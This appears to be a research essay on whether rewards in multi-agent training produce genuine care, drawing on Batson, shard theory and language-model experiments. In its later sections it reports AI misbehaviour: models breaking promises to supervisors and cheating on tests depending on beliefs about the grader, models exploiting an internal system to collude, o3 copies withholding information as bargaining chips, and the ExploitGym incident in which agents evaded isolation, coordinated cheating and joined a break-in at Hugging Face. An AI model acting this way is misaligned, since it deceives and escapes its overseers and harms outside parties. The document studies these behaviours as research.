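In a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a girl with a fatal illness who was on a charity's waiting list. They could move her ahead of children who needed help more or had waited longer. Of those asked to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective. Caring about one person's outcome can therefore lead someone to serve the group less well, and a team score would penalise the kind of concern Batson was trying to detect.

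#### The help goes unseen

Other agents may see a trained agent help, and the reward function may count the result. An agent that trades favours has no reason to help when no other agent will find out. An agent that wants a high score should help in private if the result counts towards its score, and should stop if it doesn't, even when every teammate is watching. An agent that values its teammate's outcome needs only to know that the help will work.

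In Batson's experiments, empathic people helped just as much when they believed nobody would know. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that their mood also depended on whether the person still needed help, even when they had no chance to give it themselves, which suggests they weren't helping only to feel good about having helped. By contrast, an agent that wanted only what a difference reward measures would not care about success it had not caused.

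Each of these experiments rules out only one egoistic explanation, so a sceptic can always propose another. For example, people might help because they believe nothing else will end their distress, although researchers could test that too. An experimenter can stop a trained agent's learning and run exact copies of it through all four cases, whereas Batson had to compare groups of different people.

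## How a reward shapes what an agent comes to value

The four cases distinguish between motives an agent already has. Which motives training produces depends on how the reward changes the policy network.

### What the update strengthens

Under the policy-gradient update, an agent becomes more likely to repeat an action that earned a high return. The update does this by strengthening whatever computations in the network pushed towards the action. A simplified policy shows how. Suppose that agent A can clean neighbour B's stretch of river or stay in its own orchard, and that four computations can push it towards cleaning:

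- a habit, which responds to dirty water in view;
- a score motive, which responds to the prospect of a higher team count;
- a trading motive, which responds to B's record of returning favours;
- care, which responds to the prospect of B having more apples.

Let φ_k be how active computation k is at that moment (negative if it pushes against cleaning), and let s_k be how strongly it pushes when active. A softmax turns the total push, the sum of all s_k φ_k, into a probability p of cleaning. On average, one episode changes the strength of computation k by

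E[Δs_k] = α p(1 − p) φ_k (G_clean − G_stay)

The reward affects learning only through the difference between the two returns. If cleaning raises the return by 2, p is 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.1, every fully active computation gains 0.05, a half-active one gains 0.025, and an inactive one gains nothing. These gains are the same whether the computation concerns the score, the water or B.

Reward therefore strengthens the two motives differently only where they lead to different acts. Suppose A receives a team reward. In nine situations out of ten, cleaning B's river raises the team's count by 1. In the tenth it lowers the count by 3, because C's river needed cleaning more. Care for B pushes towards cleaning all ten times, so it gains a total of 9 − 3 = 6. The score motive pushes towards cleaning nine times and against it once, and is strengthened each time, so it gains 9 + 3 = 12. Care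 therefore grows half as fast, and it would shrink if such conflicts made up more than a quarter of all situations. If they never arose, the rewards would favour neither motive, and the outcome would depend on which computations the agent already had.

### Reward as a reinforcer

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that trained agents do not generally aim at reward, because reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. In Turner's example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the first bite triggers reward in the brain. That reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was already having them.

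Turner also answers two arguments that training with reward must produce agents that want reward. The first is that training selects agents for high reward. But if reward arrives exactly when an agent reaches some goal, selecting for reward is equally selecting for reaching the goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people care chiefly about that. The second argument cites theorems that certain learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the learner explores every option, and a real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

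Turner's argument supports the earlier doubt about the sceptic's premise 1, that each agent acts to get as much of its own reward as it can. De Font Reaulx finds a similar ambiguity in attempts to say what reward corresponds to in people. Reward is supposed to be both a simple innate signal that drives learning and something a person tries to achieve, and these requirements conflict.

Turner and Quintin Pope developed the positive side of this view as shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, built up by past reinforcement, that becomes active in particular contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises how one might form. A person sees a friend smile, which triggers reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. With enough repetition, this produces a "friendship shard",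 which steers the person towards plans that involve the friend.

A person with such a shard, a learned concern for a friend, wants to see the friend, not to receive a brain signal. This concern could form because the reward depended on how the friend was doing and arrived while thoughts about the friend were active. A stable shard might even help preserve itself, since someone who cares about a friend has a reason to refuse a drug that would replace this concern with a craving for the drug.

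Shard theory began as an informal account that did not define a shard precisely enough for a researcher to find one in a network and measure it. It is most useful here for asking what the agent in each set-up was computing when it received the reward.

### When agents might pursue reward itself

Turner's argument mainly concerned agents that learn a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that a wide range of other algorithms do make reward the target. An agent that plans with a learned model of its environment can predict the reward for each plan and choose the one with the highest. If such an agent learned that B's apples no longer counted toward its reward, it could stop helping B at once, before further training weakened any habit of helping.

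Language models raise another difficulty. A child learns to love its friends long before it hears of the brain's reward system, but before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read about reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores. Reward-seeking thoughts can therefore be among the first that training strengthens. In 2025 Turner accepted this point and said reward optimization now seemed more likely than it had in 2022. Turner still expects that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously, and notes that a model tampered with its own reward in only 8 of 33,000 trials of an Anthropic experiment designed to lead it to do so.

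Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat these views as competing answers to one question. Training strengthens a motive to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to keep it. They describe three kinds of motivation that can fit the same rewards equally well:

- **Reward-seekers** aim at reward, or at something close to it, such as keeping their influence over the model's behaviour.
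- **Schemers** behave well in training because this brings them power that they want for some other, long-term goal.
- **Kludges** combine many narrower motives and habits, each active in some contexts, that together earn a high reward.

In a team, an agent that values the score would help its teammates in order to raise it, while an agent that only wants the team's trust would help until it no longer needed that trust. The third kind, a kludge, might combine habits, rules and some care for its teammates. Because rewards alone don't determine which of the three develops, Mallen and Shlegeris look to other influences. General motives may be simpler for a network to store, while narrow habits are faster to compute. Varied training also favors general motives, because when an agent has no habit that fits a new task but knows what would score well, training strengthens its use of that knowledge.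 An agent trained in a single game such as Fetch could manage with habits, whereas a model trained on thousands of tasks has more to gain from attending to the score.

What an agent comes to value also depends on its earlier training. Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that training on human text gives models an early grasp of ideas such as helpfulness and honesty. A model can understand these ideas without being motivated by them, but later training is more likely to turn them into motives if the model already has them. A grid-world agent that starts from a random network has no concept of another's welfare for a reward to strengthen.

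### Evidence on reward-seeking in language models

Watching behaviour in training can't show whether a model aims at reward, because a model that serves its users well and one that serves its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards good service. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. Their method has four steps:

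1. They write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set, without showing it any examples of models acting on the beliefs.
4. They give both copies the same task and measure how much their behaviour differs.

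The researchers did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The swap matters because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style of code may infer that users like it too. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

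They then tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run of reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
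|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Later versions also sided with the grader more on questions of coding style, while their responses to other parties changed much less. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original.

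This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about reward, but it does not show that the model wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval as an end and one that seeks it to protect another goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes about o3's reasoning at the end of this kind of training that "we can't tell what it is".

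Other behaviour looks more like habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can learn to skip difficult tests by rote, without considering how its work is scored. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces a 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR in which a model cheated on 80% of attempts. Asking it not to "reward hack" lowered this to 70%, and asking it to use only methods that the designer likely intended raised it to 95%. A model that wanted to please the person asking would have responded differently, but either a strong habit or an interest in the test score could explain the result. The debate in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is about this distinction between habit and interest in the score. One side sees Anthropic's Opus models as obeying an overpowering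 trained urge, while the other holds that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

Successful cheating strengthens the motive behind it, whatever that motive is. Rogero notes that OpenAI kept training models while they were exploiting an internal system to exchange messages, which reinforced cooperation in finding exploits. A reward can therefore make agents better at working together without making them any kinder.

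#### Can a good motive survive a reward that works against it?

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well a motive taught beforehand withstands rewards that work against it in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained the small open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. One version gave no reasons for the rules, another stated that the model must follow them because its constitution assigns them, and a third derived the other rules from a commitment to America's interests. They then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that were rewritten as mathematics problems.

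The rules slowed the change but did not prevent it. After 60 steps of this training, models that had learned the rules gave harmful answers to 60% of the rewritten requests, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 steps, the rates were about the same. The reasons behind the rules made little difference. In 92% of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers.

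Some of the rule training survived a different course that rewarded cheating on coding tasks. Afterward, the rule-trained models still cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike those in the course. This suggests that an agent that learns to help can stay concerned for a teammate in situations that a contrary reward doesn't cover, while in the rewarded situations it learns exceptions and justifies them. The experiment covers one small model and rewards that directly contradicted its rules, so it is weaker evidence about rewards that merely leave the teammate out.

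### What each set-up reinforces

The update formula suggests three things to check in any set-up: what the agent computes when helping is rewarded, whether that computation includes how the other agent is doing, and how much of the reward doesn't depend on the agent's own action.

Training on a team reward encourages a network to represent only what helps it earn the return. In Fetch, an agent benefits from knowing where its partner is, so that they can alternate, but not from knowing how well off its partner is. If the reward is instead the group's total apples, and agent A can raise it only by cleaning B's river, then predicting how many apples B will get helps A decide when to clean. Among team rewards, this one is the most likely to lead A to care about B, because A's representation of B's gains is active when the reward arrives. A shared reward for winning does not encourage care in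 this way.

Noisy credit weakens the connection between the reward and what an agent comes to value. In the gathering example with a hundred teammates, if p is 0.5 and the training program subtracts the average return, the useful part of each update has size 0.25α and the random part 2.5α. The random parts largely cancel over many episodes, but the useful total takes about 100 episodes to catch up, compared with one episode when there is a single teammate. Until then, computations unrelated to helping drift at random by at least as much as helpful ones grow. Better credit assignment removes much of this drift, but it does so by isolating the agent's own contribution. Under VDN, for example, a teammate's success that the agent neither saw nor caused has little effect on the agent's training.

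**Individual reward.** Suppose that helping a partner lowers A's reward by 1 and that half of A's partners later return a favour worth 3. A gains 2 from helping partners who repay and loses 1 on the rest. Care pushes towards helping all of them, so it grows at an average rate of 0.5 per encounter. If A can tell the partners apart, a trading motive pushes towards helping those who repay and against helping the rest, so it grows at a rate of 1.5. If fewer than a third of partners repaid, care would shrink even though trading still increased A's reward.

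Individual rewards can still teach an agent a lot about others. The learning-aware agents that extorted naive partners had to track how those partners changed. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, found that an agent that models other minds outcompeted established strategies in an evolutionary contest and sustained cooperation in more settings. An agent needs some such model both to care about others and to exploit them. But cooperation does not always require agents to see how others fare, and *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) studies it among agents that do not observe one another's rewards.

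When designers set the weights by hand and weight both agents' gains equally (w = 0.5), an act that lowers A's own gains by 1 and raises B's by 4 increases A's training reward by 1.5, even if B can never return the benefit. Of the three set-ups, this one rewards thoughts about B's gains most consistently, and the reward network in Cleanup resembles it. But B's apple count and B's welfare rise together throughout training, so the update strengthens concern for the count as readily as concern for B.

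Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to tell score-seeking from care in agents that can hold written beliefs. One copy of the agent would learn that the score counts B's apples but B already has plenty. Another copy would learn that the score ignores B's apples but B is hungry. A score-seeking agent would help B more in the first case, while an agent that cares about B would help more in the second.

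### An evolved reward is still a reward

Two motives that produce the same behaviour earn the same reward, and evolving the reward weights doesn't solve this problem. Selection, rather than a designer, then determines whether others' gains count, but it acts only on the behaviour of agents trained with each reward function. Two reward functions that produce the same behaviour in the test games therefore have the same fitness.

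The question therefore arises at two levels. At the outer level, which reward functions survive depends on who plays with whom, as Hamilton's rule describes. At the inner level, an agent's values form as it learns from the surviving function, through the same update as before. Turner's point about natural selection applies at both levels, since neither selection nor learning has to copy its own target into what it produces.

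Evolved rewards can even make it unclear which behaviour is being rewarded. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the running totals of agents' gains faded slowly. If a reward network gave reward in proportion to these totals, half of the reward for a neighbour's apple would arrive within about 27 steps and the rest later. As it arrived, it would strengthen whatever the agent happened to be doing, whether that was cleaning or wandering around.

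Still, a reward can produce values that its source did not have. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy note that reward functions often mix people's final goals with goals that are only steps towards them, so an agent may come to pursue a step for its own sake. This is a failure for designers, but it may be the most plausible way for care to develop. Selection favours rewarding others' gains only as a means to fitness, but an agent that learns from the evolved reward could treat those gains as an end.

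Selection could also favour such an agent if the test games were varied enough. Suppose each generation had to help others with unfamiliar problems, such as a jammed gate or a blocked path. Agents that had learned only to clean would fail these tests, while agents that wanted their neighbours to do well might pass, so the motive would affect fitness. Wang and colleagues evolved only 14 numbers and tested their agents in the game in which they learned, so selection could not favour the motive in this way.

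### Does social training produce kindness?

People came to care about one another through some combination of evolution, upbringing and reward. Researchers disagree about how much of that process would carry over to artificial agents.

#### Other traits can do the same work

The hopeful argument runs roughly as follows. Agents that grow up among others get better results by treating them well, and people are good at detecting those who only pretend to care, so real concern may be a common result of social learning. Nate Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, gives four reasons to doubt it:

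- Kindness helped our ancestors to form alliances, but a reputation for honesty, motives that others can easily read or a complete merger with one's allies could have done the same work.
- Human kindness has many adjustable details, such as how much of another's goals to adopt, how long patience lasts and how to guard against fakers. A different mind would probably fill these in differently, with a result that people would not recognise as kind.
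- Empathy may depend on the human brain using the same machinery to model itself and others, so that imagining another's pain hurts. An artificial agent might have no such overlap.
- Even if an agent acquired some kindness, it might discard it on reflection. An agent that was kind only to people it could see might resolve the inconsistency by ceasing to be kind at all.

The experiments support the first reason. The 500 learners that cooperated under a reputation rule needed only to respond to good and bad labels, and learning-aware agents cooperated with each other while extorting naive partners. Legible motives are a less convincing substitute for real concern, because partners that can read an agent's motives will notice if it has the wrong ones. This is why the economic models favour real concern when preferences are visible and generosity draws a generous response.

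Supporters of shard theory agree that kindness will not appear on its own, but they think designers can produce it without repeating human evolution, with its particular ancestors and slow neurons. If empathy depends on modelling others with one's own machinery, designers can build agents that do so. Such agents may be easier to produce, since learning tends to take shortcuts, such as reusing one network. Giving every agent in a team the same network, as in some of the VDN experiments, is a crude step in this direction, though those experiments did not test whether it produced empathy.

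On the question of reflection, they reply that an agent that already values others and endorses doing so would avoid any change it foresees would remove this value. The value would then be most at risk earlier, when the agent has it but has not yet endorsed it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out reflection, which may matter a great deal. Khursheed and colleagues observed models explaining why their rules did not apply. This shows how an agent could argue itself out of a value, but in that case the rewards were pushing the models to do so.

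#### Learning what others want

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, thinks that an agent raised among others will learn what they want without special help, because predicting them requires it. The hard part is connecting this knowledge to the agent's own aims. Cannell proposes to do this in stages:

1. The agent starts out seeking its own empowerment, meaning control over its future, which drives it to explore and learn.
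2. While learning to predict others, it forms an internal model of their goals.
3. A simple built-in circuit, designed to be active in roughly the same situations as that model, locates it by the match between their activity. Cannell calls this proxy matching and sees a natural example in imprinting, through which young animals learn whom to follow.
4. The agent's aims gradually shift from its own empowerment to the goals, or the empowerment, of others.

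Cannell would test the result in simulated worlds whose inhabitants do not know that they are simulated. An agent that had won great power would have to choose between keeping it and giving up its own life to restore everyone else's. Human judges would score the choice, but the agent would never receive the score as a reward, so it could not learn to please them.

This design addresses the gap between an apple count and a neighbour's welfare, because the agent would aim at its own best estimate of what the neighbour wants. But proxy matching could lead the agent to value the wrong thing, such as signs of contentment instead of contentment. An agent that aims at a neighbour's empowerment can also miss what the neighbour wants. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes an agent can bring about. If opening a gate lets B reach 16 places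 instead of 8, B's empowerment rises from 3 bits to 4. An agent that served B's empowerment would open the gate even if B wanted it shut to keep out the wind.

#### Innate drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might inform AI design, doubts that social experience is enough to make someone care about others, because some sociopaths grow up in the same society as everyone else and receive similar feedback without coming to care. This suggests that the innate reward system plays a large part. Byrnes says that nobody knows what this system rewards in humans, so it can't yet be copied, and that social interaction may be needed as well.

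McKee and colleagues' mixed populations fit this view, because agents with different reward targets acted differently even though they learned in the same games with the same partners. That result concerns behaviour rather than values, but it shows that a shared environment does not erase the effects of different rewards. Shard theorists find the same idea encouraging, because designers control an artificial agent's rewards far more closely than any parent controls a child's and so can choose which acts to reinforce. But designers reinforce what looks like kindness, and if the agent was seeking approval, the reward strengthens approval-seeking.

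#### Correlated strategies

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms's explanation that cooperation spreads through assortment, the tendency of cooperators to interact with each other. Assortment arises because genes spread locally and people copy successful neighbours. Demski expects this to help little with powerful AI, because such an AI would not have grown up among people and would have little reason to treat its choices as correlated with theirs.

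Pope objects that this explains why evolution favoured kindness, not how a brain produces it, and that the Wright brothers learned to fly by studying birds, not by repeating their evolution. Demski answers that learning within a lifetime also involves imitating success, so the same explanation applies there. The argument implies that agents that share a network or train with copies of themselves might cooperate only within their group, because their strategies are almost perfectly correlated with each other and hardly at all with an outsider's. Human kindness has a similar limit, since most people are much less kind to animals that have no power over them.

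In *Scaling alignment*, the company Softmax plans to use social learning, training many agents together in simple simulated games where each learns its role from the others. Elsewhere, Softmax describes basic interdependence, through trade and game theory, as "the seed of care". Interdependence alone did not produce care among the agents that cooperated for repayment in the experiments described earlier. They stopped trading when their partner could no longer respond.

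#### What the positions predict

Applied to the three kinds of reward, the arguments lead to different expectations:

| Position | Team reward | Individual reward | Evolved reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Good teamwork without kindness | Trade and reputation | Perhaps some concern, in an unfamiliar and fragile form |
| Shard theory | Care, if thoughts about teammates' gains are active when reward arrives | Mostly trading, with care where it coincided with repayment | Care, if the evolved reward responds to how others fare |
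| Cannell | Little, unless a mechanism links others' goals to the agent's own | Good models of others, used selfishly | Care, if selection finds such a mechanism |
| Byrnes | Little, because a shared payment is not a social drive | Little, for the same reason as in sociopaths | Care, if selection finds the right drive |
| Demski | Cooperation mainly among similar agents | Cooperation where similar agents meet often | Concern for similar agents, not for outsiders |

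Some of these expectations can be tested with existing methods. To compare the shard theorists with Soares, an experimenter could train two teams on the same total reward and let only one see each member's gains separately. The experimenter would then switch learning off and offer both teams a new way to help that did not affect their score. Shard theory predicts more help from the team that could see individual gains, while Soares's argument gives no reason to expect any from either. To test Byrnes's claim, the experimenter would vary only the reward function and keep the games and partners the same. To test Demski's, the experimenter would replace copies with partners from separate training runs and see whether the agents help them as readily.

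## Language-model agents trained in teams and scored alone

A grid-world agent can affect its teammates only through moves such as cleaning a river or dropping a key. Agents built on language models can also tell one another what they know, so a team reward can train them to communicate. The same model may then work on its own task alongside other agents whose results do not count towards its score. How it treats those agents is evidence of what it learned from team training.

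### A reward for the team's best answer

In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of one small language model, using a method of the same name. No agent leads or has a set role, and each works on its own copy of the problem. Each agent has one tool for sending text to a teammate or to everyone, and another for reading the messages it has received. Agents can't see each other's reasoning, so they can coordinate only through the messages they choose to send and read.

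The whole team receives one reward:

R = S · (1 − 0.25 · min(1, T/(N·L)))

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. T is the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the N agents wrote, and L is the most that each may write. A team that succeeds receives 0.875 if it uses half its token allowance and 0.75 if it uses all of it, and a team that fails receives 0. The penalty for tokens discourages redundant messages, but a successful team always receives more than a failing one. The penalty does not apply to failing teams, because otherwise a team about to fail could raise its reward by giving up early.

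Jha and colleagues considered adding up the agents' results instead, but then a larger team would score higher just for its size. They also rejected the average because it rewards each agent for being right itself, which would encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. Suppose one agent of four finds the answer while the other three search elsewhere and find nothing. Before the token penalty, the best-answer reward is 1 and the average is 0.25. If the other three had repeated the successful agent's work, the average would have risen to 1, while the best-answer reward would have stayed the same.

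An agent's own answer therefore affects the reward only when no teammate answers correctly. This reward is a win rather than a sum of gains, in the terms used earlier.

To decide what to reinforce, the training program has eight separate teams attempt each problem and compares their rewards:

A = (R − average of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Each team's A applies to every token its members wrote. If two teams earn 0.9 and six fail, A is about 1.73 for the successful teams and −0.58 for the others. Comparing the eight teams cancels whatever they all did alike, but it does not distinguish between members of a team, so the risk of idle agents remains.

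### When an individual reward stops agents from sharing

In one of the two tasks, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any member submits the full list in ascending order. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the hard part is sharing them. Jha and colleagues compared the team reward with two alternatives that used the same amount of practice. One rewarded each agent only for its own correct list. The other trained agents to imitate the attempts of successful teams.

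| Training | Problems solved by teams of four |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 93% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% |
| Individual reward | 13% |

Under the individual reward, an agent's number is useful only to its teammates, and sending it uses up tokens. More and more agents learned to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many never sent theirs. They faced a social dilemma, like the agents that could each put a point into a shared pool.

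Under the team reward, about half the teams had a silent member early in training. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on the shortest workable routine, in which each agent broadcasts its number once. The few teams that used this routine early on succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages, so training reinforced it.

The routine also worked in groups larger than those the agents had trained in. The agents trained on a team reward kept their lead over both alternatives in groups of up to twelve, but every method performed poorly at sixteen. If an agent received and correctly recorded each number 90% of the time, it would collect the whole list 73% of the time in a group of four but only 21% of the time in a group of sixteen.

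In the other task, each agent searches its own copy of a maze with 391 rooms and one exit, and the first to reach the exit wins for the team. Agents learned to claim branches and report the ones they had finished. Without messages, the success rate of teams trained on the shared reward was 19 percentage points lower. The individual reward worked about as well as the team reward in this task. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit alone and that its teammates' reports help it do so. This explains why agents read reports, but is a weaker explanation of why they send them. Agents in this task had first learned from demonstrations that included messages, whereas those in the number task started from the untrained base model. The maze agents may have kept a habit of reporting because the individual reward did little to discourage it.

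These results come from two tasks, two small models and one training run per condition. In every test the team succeeded or failed as a whole, so the results do not show whether the agents would keep sharing once each had its own score.

### Leaders and subagents

In many systems, a lead agent splits a task among subagents. Training methods for these systems differ in which agents are rewarded. M-GRPO trains both the lead agent and its subagents, and the subagents' training depends on whether the lead's final answer is right. WideSeek-R1, which trains agents to gather large numbers of facts, also trains subagents on the lead's result. PARL, the method behind the Kimi model's agent swarms, trains only the lead agent. Its subagents are frozen copies of the model that receive no reward, so there is no need to work out from one final answer which of them did well.

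Some systems combine a collective reward with a fixed hierarchy. Jha and colleagues describe one called Avalon-M1, in which a chief executive agent hires specialists and organises their work.

These choices affect what an agent can learn about helping. A subagent usually submits no answer of its own, so it has no score to give up for another agent. If its reward depends on the lead's result, training can teach it that it is rewarded for carrying out another agent's request, even when it can't tell what the request is for. An s3 agent submits its own answer, and it can learn that losing this answer is harmless if a teammate succeeds. A frozen subagent can't learn either of these things, because its weights don't change.

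### Testing a learned payoff in new games

To see whether a lesson of this kind carries over, researchers can train a model in one game and test it in another. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b, an open language model with about two billion parameters. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. The payoffs were those used earlier, except that exploiting a cooperator paid 4 instead of 5. To keep the model from reciting what it had read about the game, the prompt never mentioned its name and called the moves "action1" and "action2". Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards:

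| Reward for each move | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | To defect |
| −3 for defecting on an opponent that cooperated last time, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect on a cooperator |
| The sum of both players' payoffs | To cooperate, which led to mutual cooperation |
| Its own payoff and the −3 penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding defection on cooperators |

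The summed reward, like the team reward in the earlier payoff table, always favours cooperating. Every prompt asked the model which move would score the most points. The model trained on the sum cooperated anyway, so its cooperation came from the reward, not the wording of the prompt.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other two-player games, with new names for the moves and an opponent that played at random. The model trained on the sum of both players' payoffs cooperated almost every time, regardless of the game's payoffs or its opponent's last move. It cooperated even in a game where the players have to defect to reach the highest total, so it seems to have learned a habit of cooperating rather than to value the total. It seems to have formed this habit because cooperating was always best in the only game it had trained on.

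When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, which also suggests that training had tied their choices partly to the labels. The model trained on the −3 penalty generalised its rule better. It almost never defected on a cooperator in any of the five games, perhaps because the rule requires only the opponent's last move and no calculation of payoffs.

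Models trained for 500 episodes on their own payoff and then 500 on a moral reward behaved at test time much like models trained on the moral reward throughout. A small model's habits can evidently change quickly when the reward changes.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Models have habits even in games they were not trained to play. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) measured these habits in a game that ten copies of a model play for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information that other agents may hold. Sending a piece to another agent costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. Agents earn money only for the tasks they complete themselves, but all are instructed to maximise the system's overall revenue.

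The best policy is to request everything you need, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that does this completes about 204 tasks. To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When the program made all the requests, an agent's main decision was whether to answer them. When the program answered all the requests, an agent had only to ask and to submit. The table gives the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the best policy's result:

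| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95% when the information arrived automatically. It did poorly when its copies had to share information themselves, because they withheld it from one another. Explicit plans to withhold or bargain appeared in 39% of o3's private reasoning passages and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One copy of o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Bargaining only slowed the agents down, because each gained most when all of them shared freely.

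Yadav and colleagues then paid agents $1,000 for each piece they sent, a tenth of the $10,000 that a completed task earned. The output of o3 nearly tripled, to about half of the best possible, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 5%. Spelling out the best policy, without the payment, raised o3's output by 83%. So part of the problem was that o3 did not turn a general instruction to cooperate into answering requests.

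The models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the ranking is of little use for judging current systems. The experiment is still useful for interpreting help that the helper loses nothing by giving. An agent indifferent to its peers has no reason either to send information or to withhold it. When an agent does send it, something else is the cause, such as the instruction, a habit or concern for the others. Across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, general ability was a poor predictor of whether agents sent information, and its correlation with the group's output was only 0.16.

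### The agents that found one another in July 2026

Language-model agents have helped each other even without a shared score. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent had its own task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. They used the messages mainly to look for ways to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

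In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three attribute about 95% of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

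The situation resembled one of the four cases that separate motives, the one where a teammate's gains no longer count toward an agent's score. No agent's score depended on how the others did, and nothing in the task told agents to help each other. But this was a natural experiment without a control group, and the agents were often wrong about how OpenAI would score them.

Most of the agents that found the message board shared what they learned freely, often with no clear benefit to their own tasks. Agents rarely offered explicit trades of one service for the same service in return. Wijk and colleagues looked for free riding, such as urging others to do the general work while pursuing one's own task, and did not notice any. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time left. Another agent, which already had the correct answer to its own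 task, posted on the board that a shared guess matched that answer.

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs, or make them fail, so that the others would learn something. In several cases the result could arrive only after that agent had stopped running. One agent noted that it would never see the evidence, but that providing it would be altruistic.

#### What the agents said they wanted

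For the 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents tag the motives that appeared in each transcript. An agent could receive several tags:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored them, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared tools or credentials | 66 |
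| Exploring to see what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software in their task | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective or returning favours | 21 |

The same analysis classified about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. So helping peers was a common theme but seldom the main reason for joining this attack.

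The tags are rough, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them closely and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the analysis, often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The bottom row also combines returning favours, which an agent can do out of self-interest, with helping peers for their own sake. The sample covers an hour in which agents rushed to join an attack, so it may not represent the volunteers in the riskier experiments, who came from other projects on the board.

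#### How much the volunteers gave up

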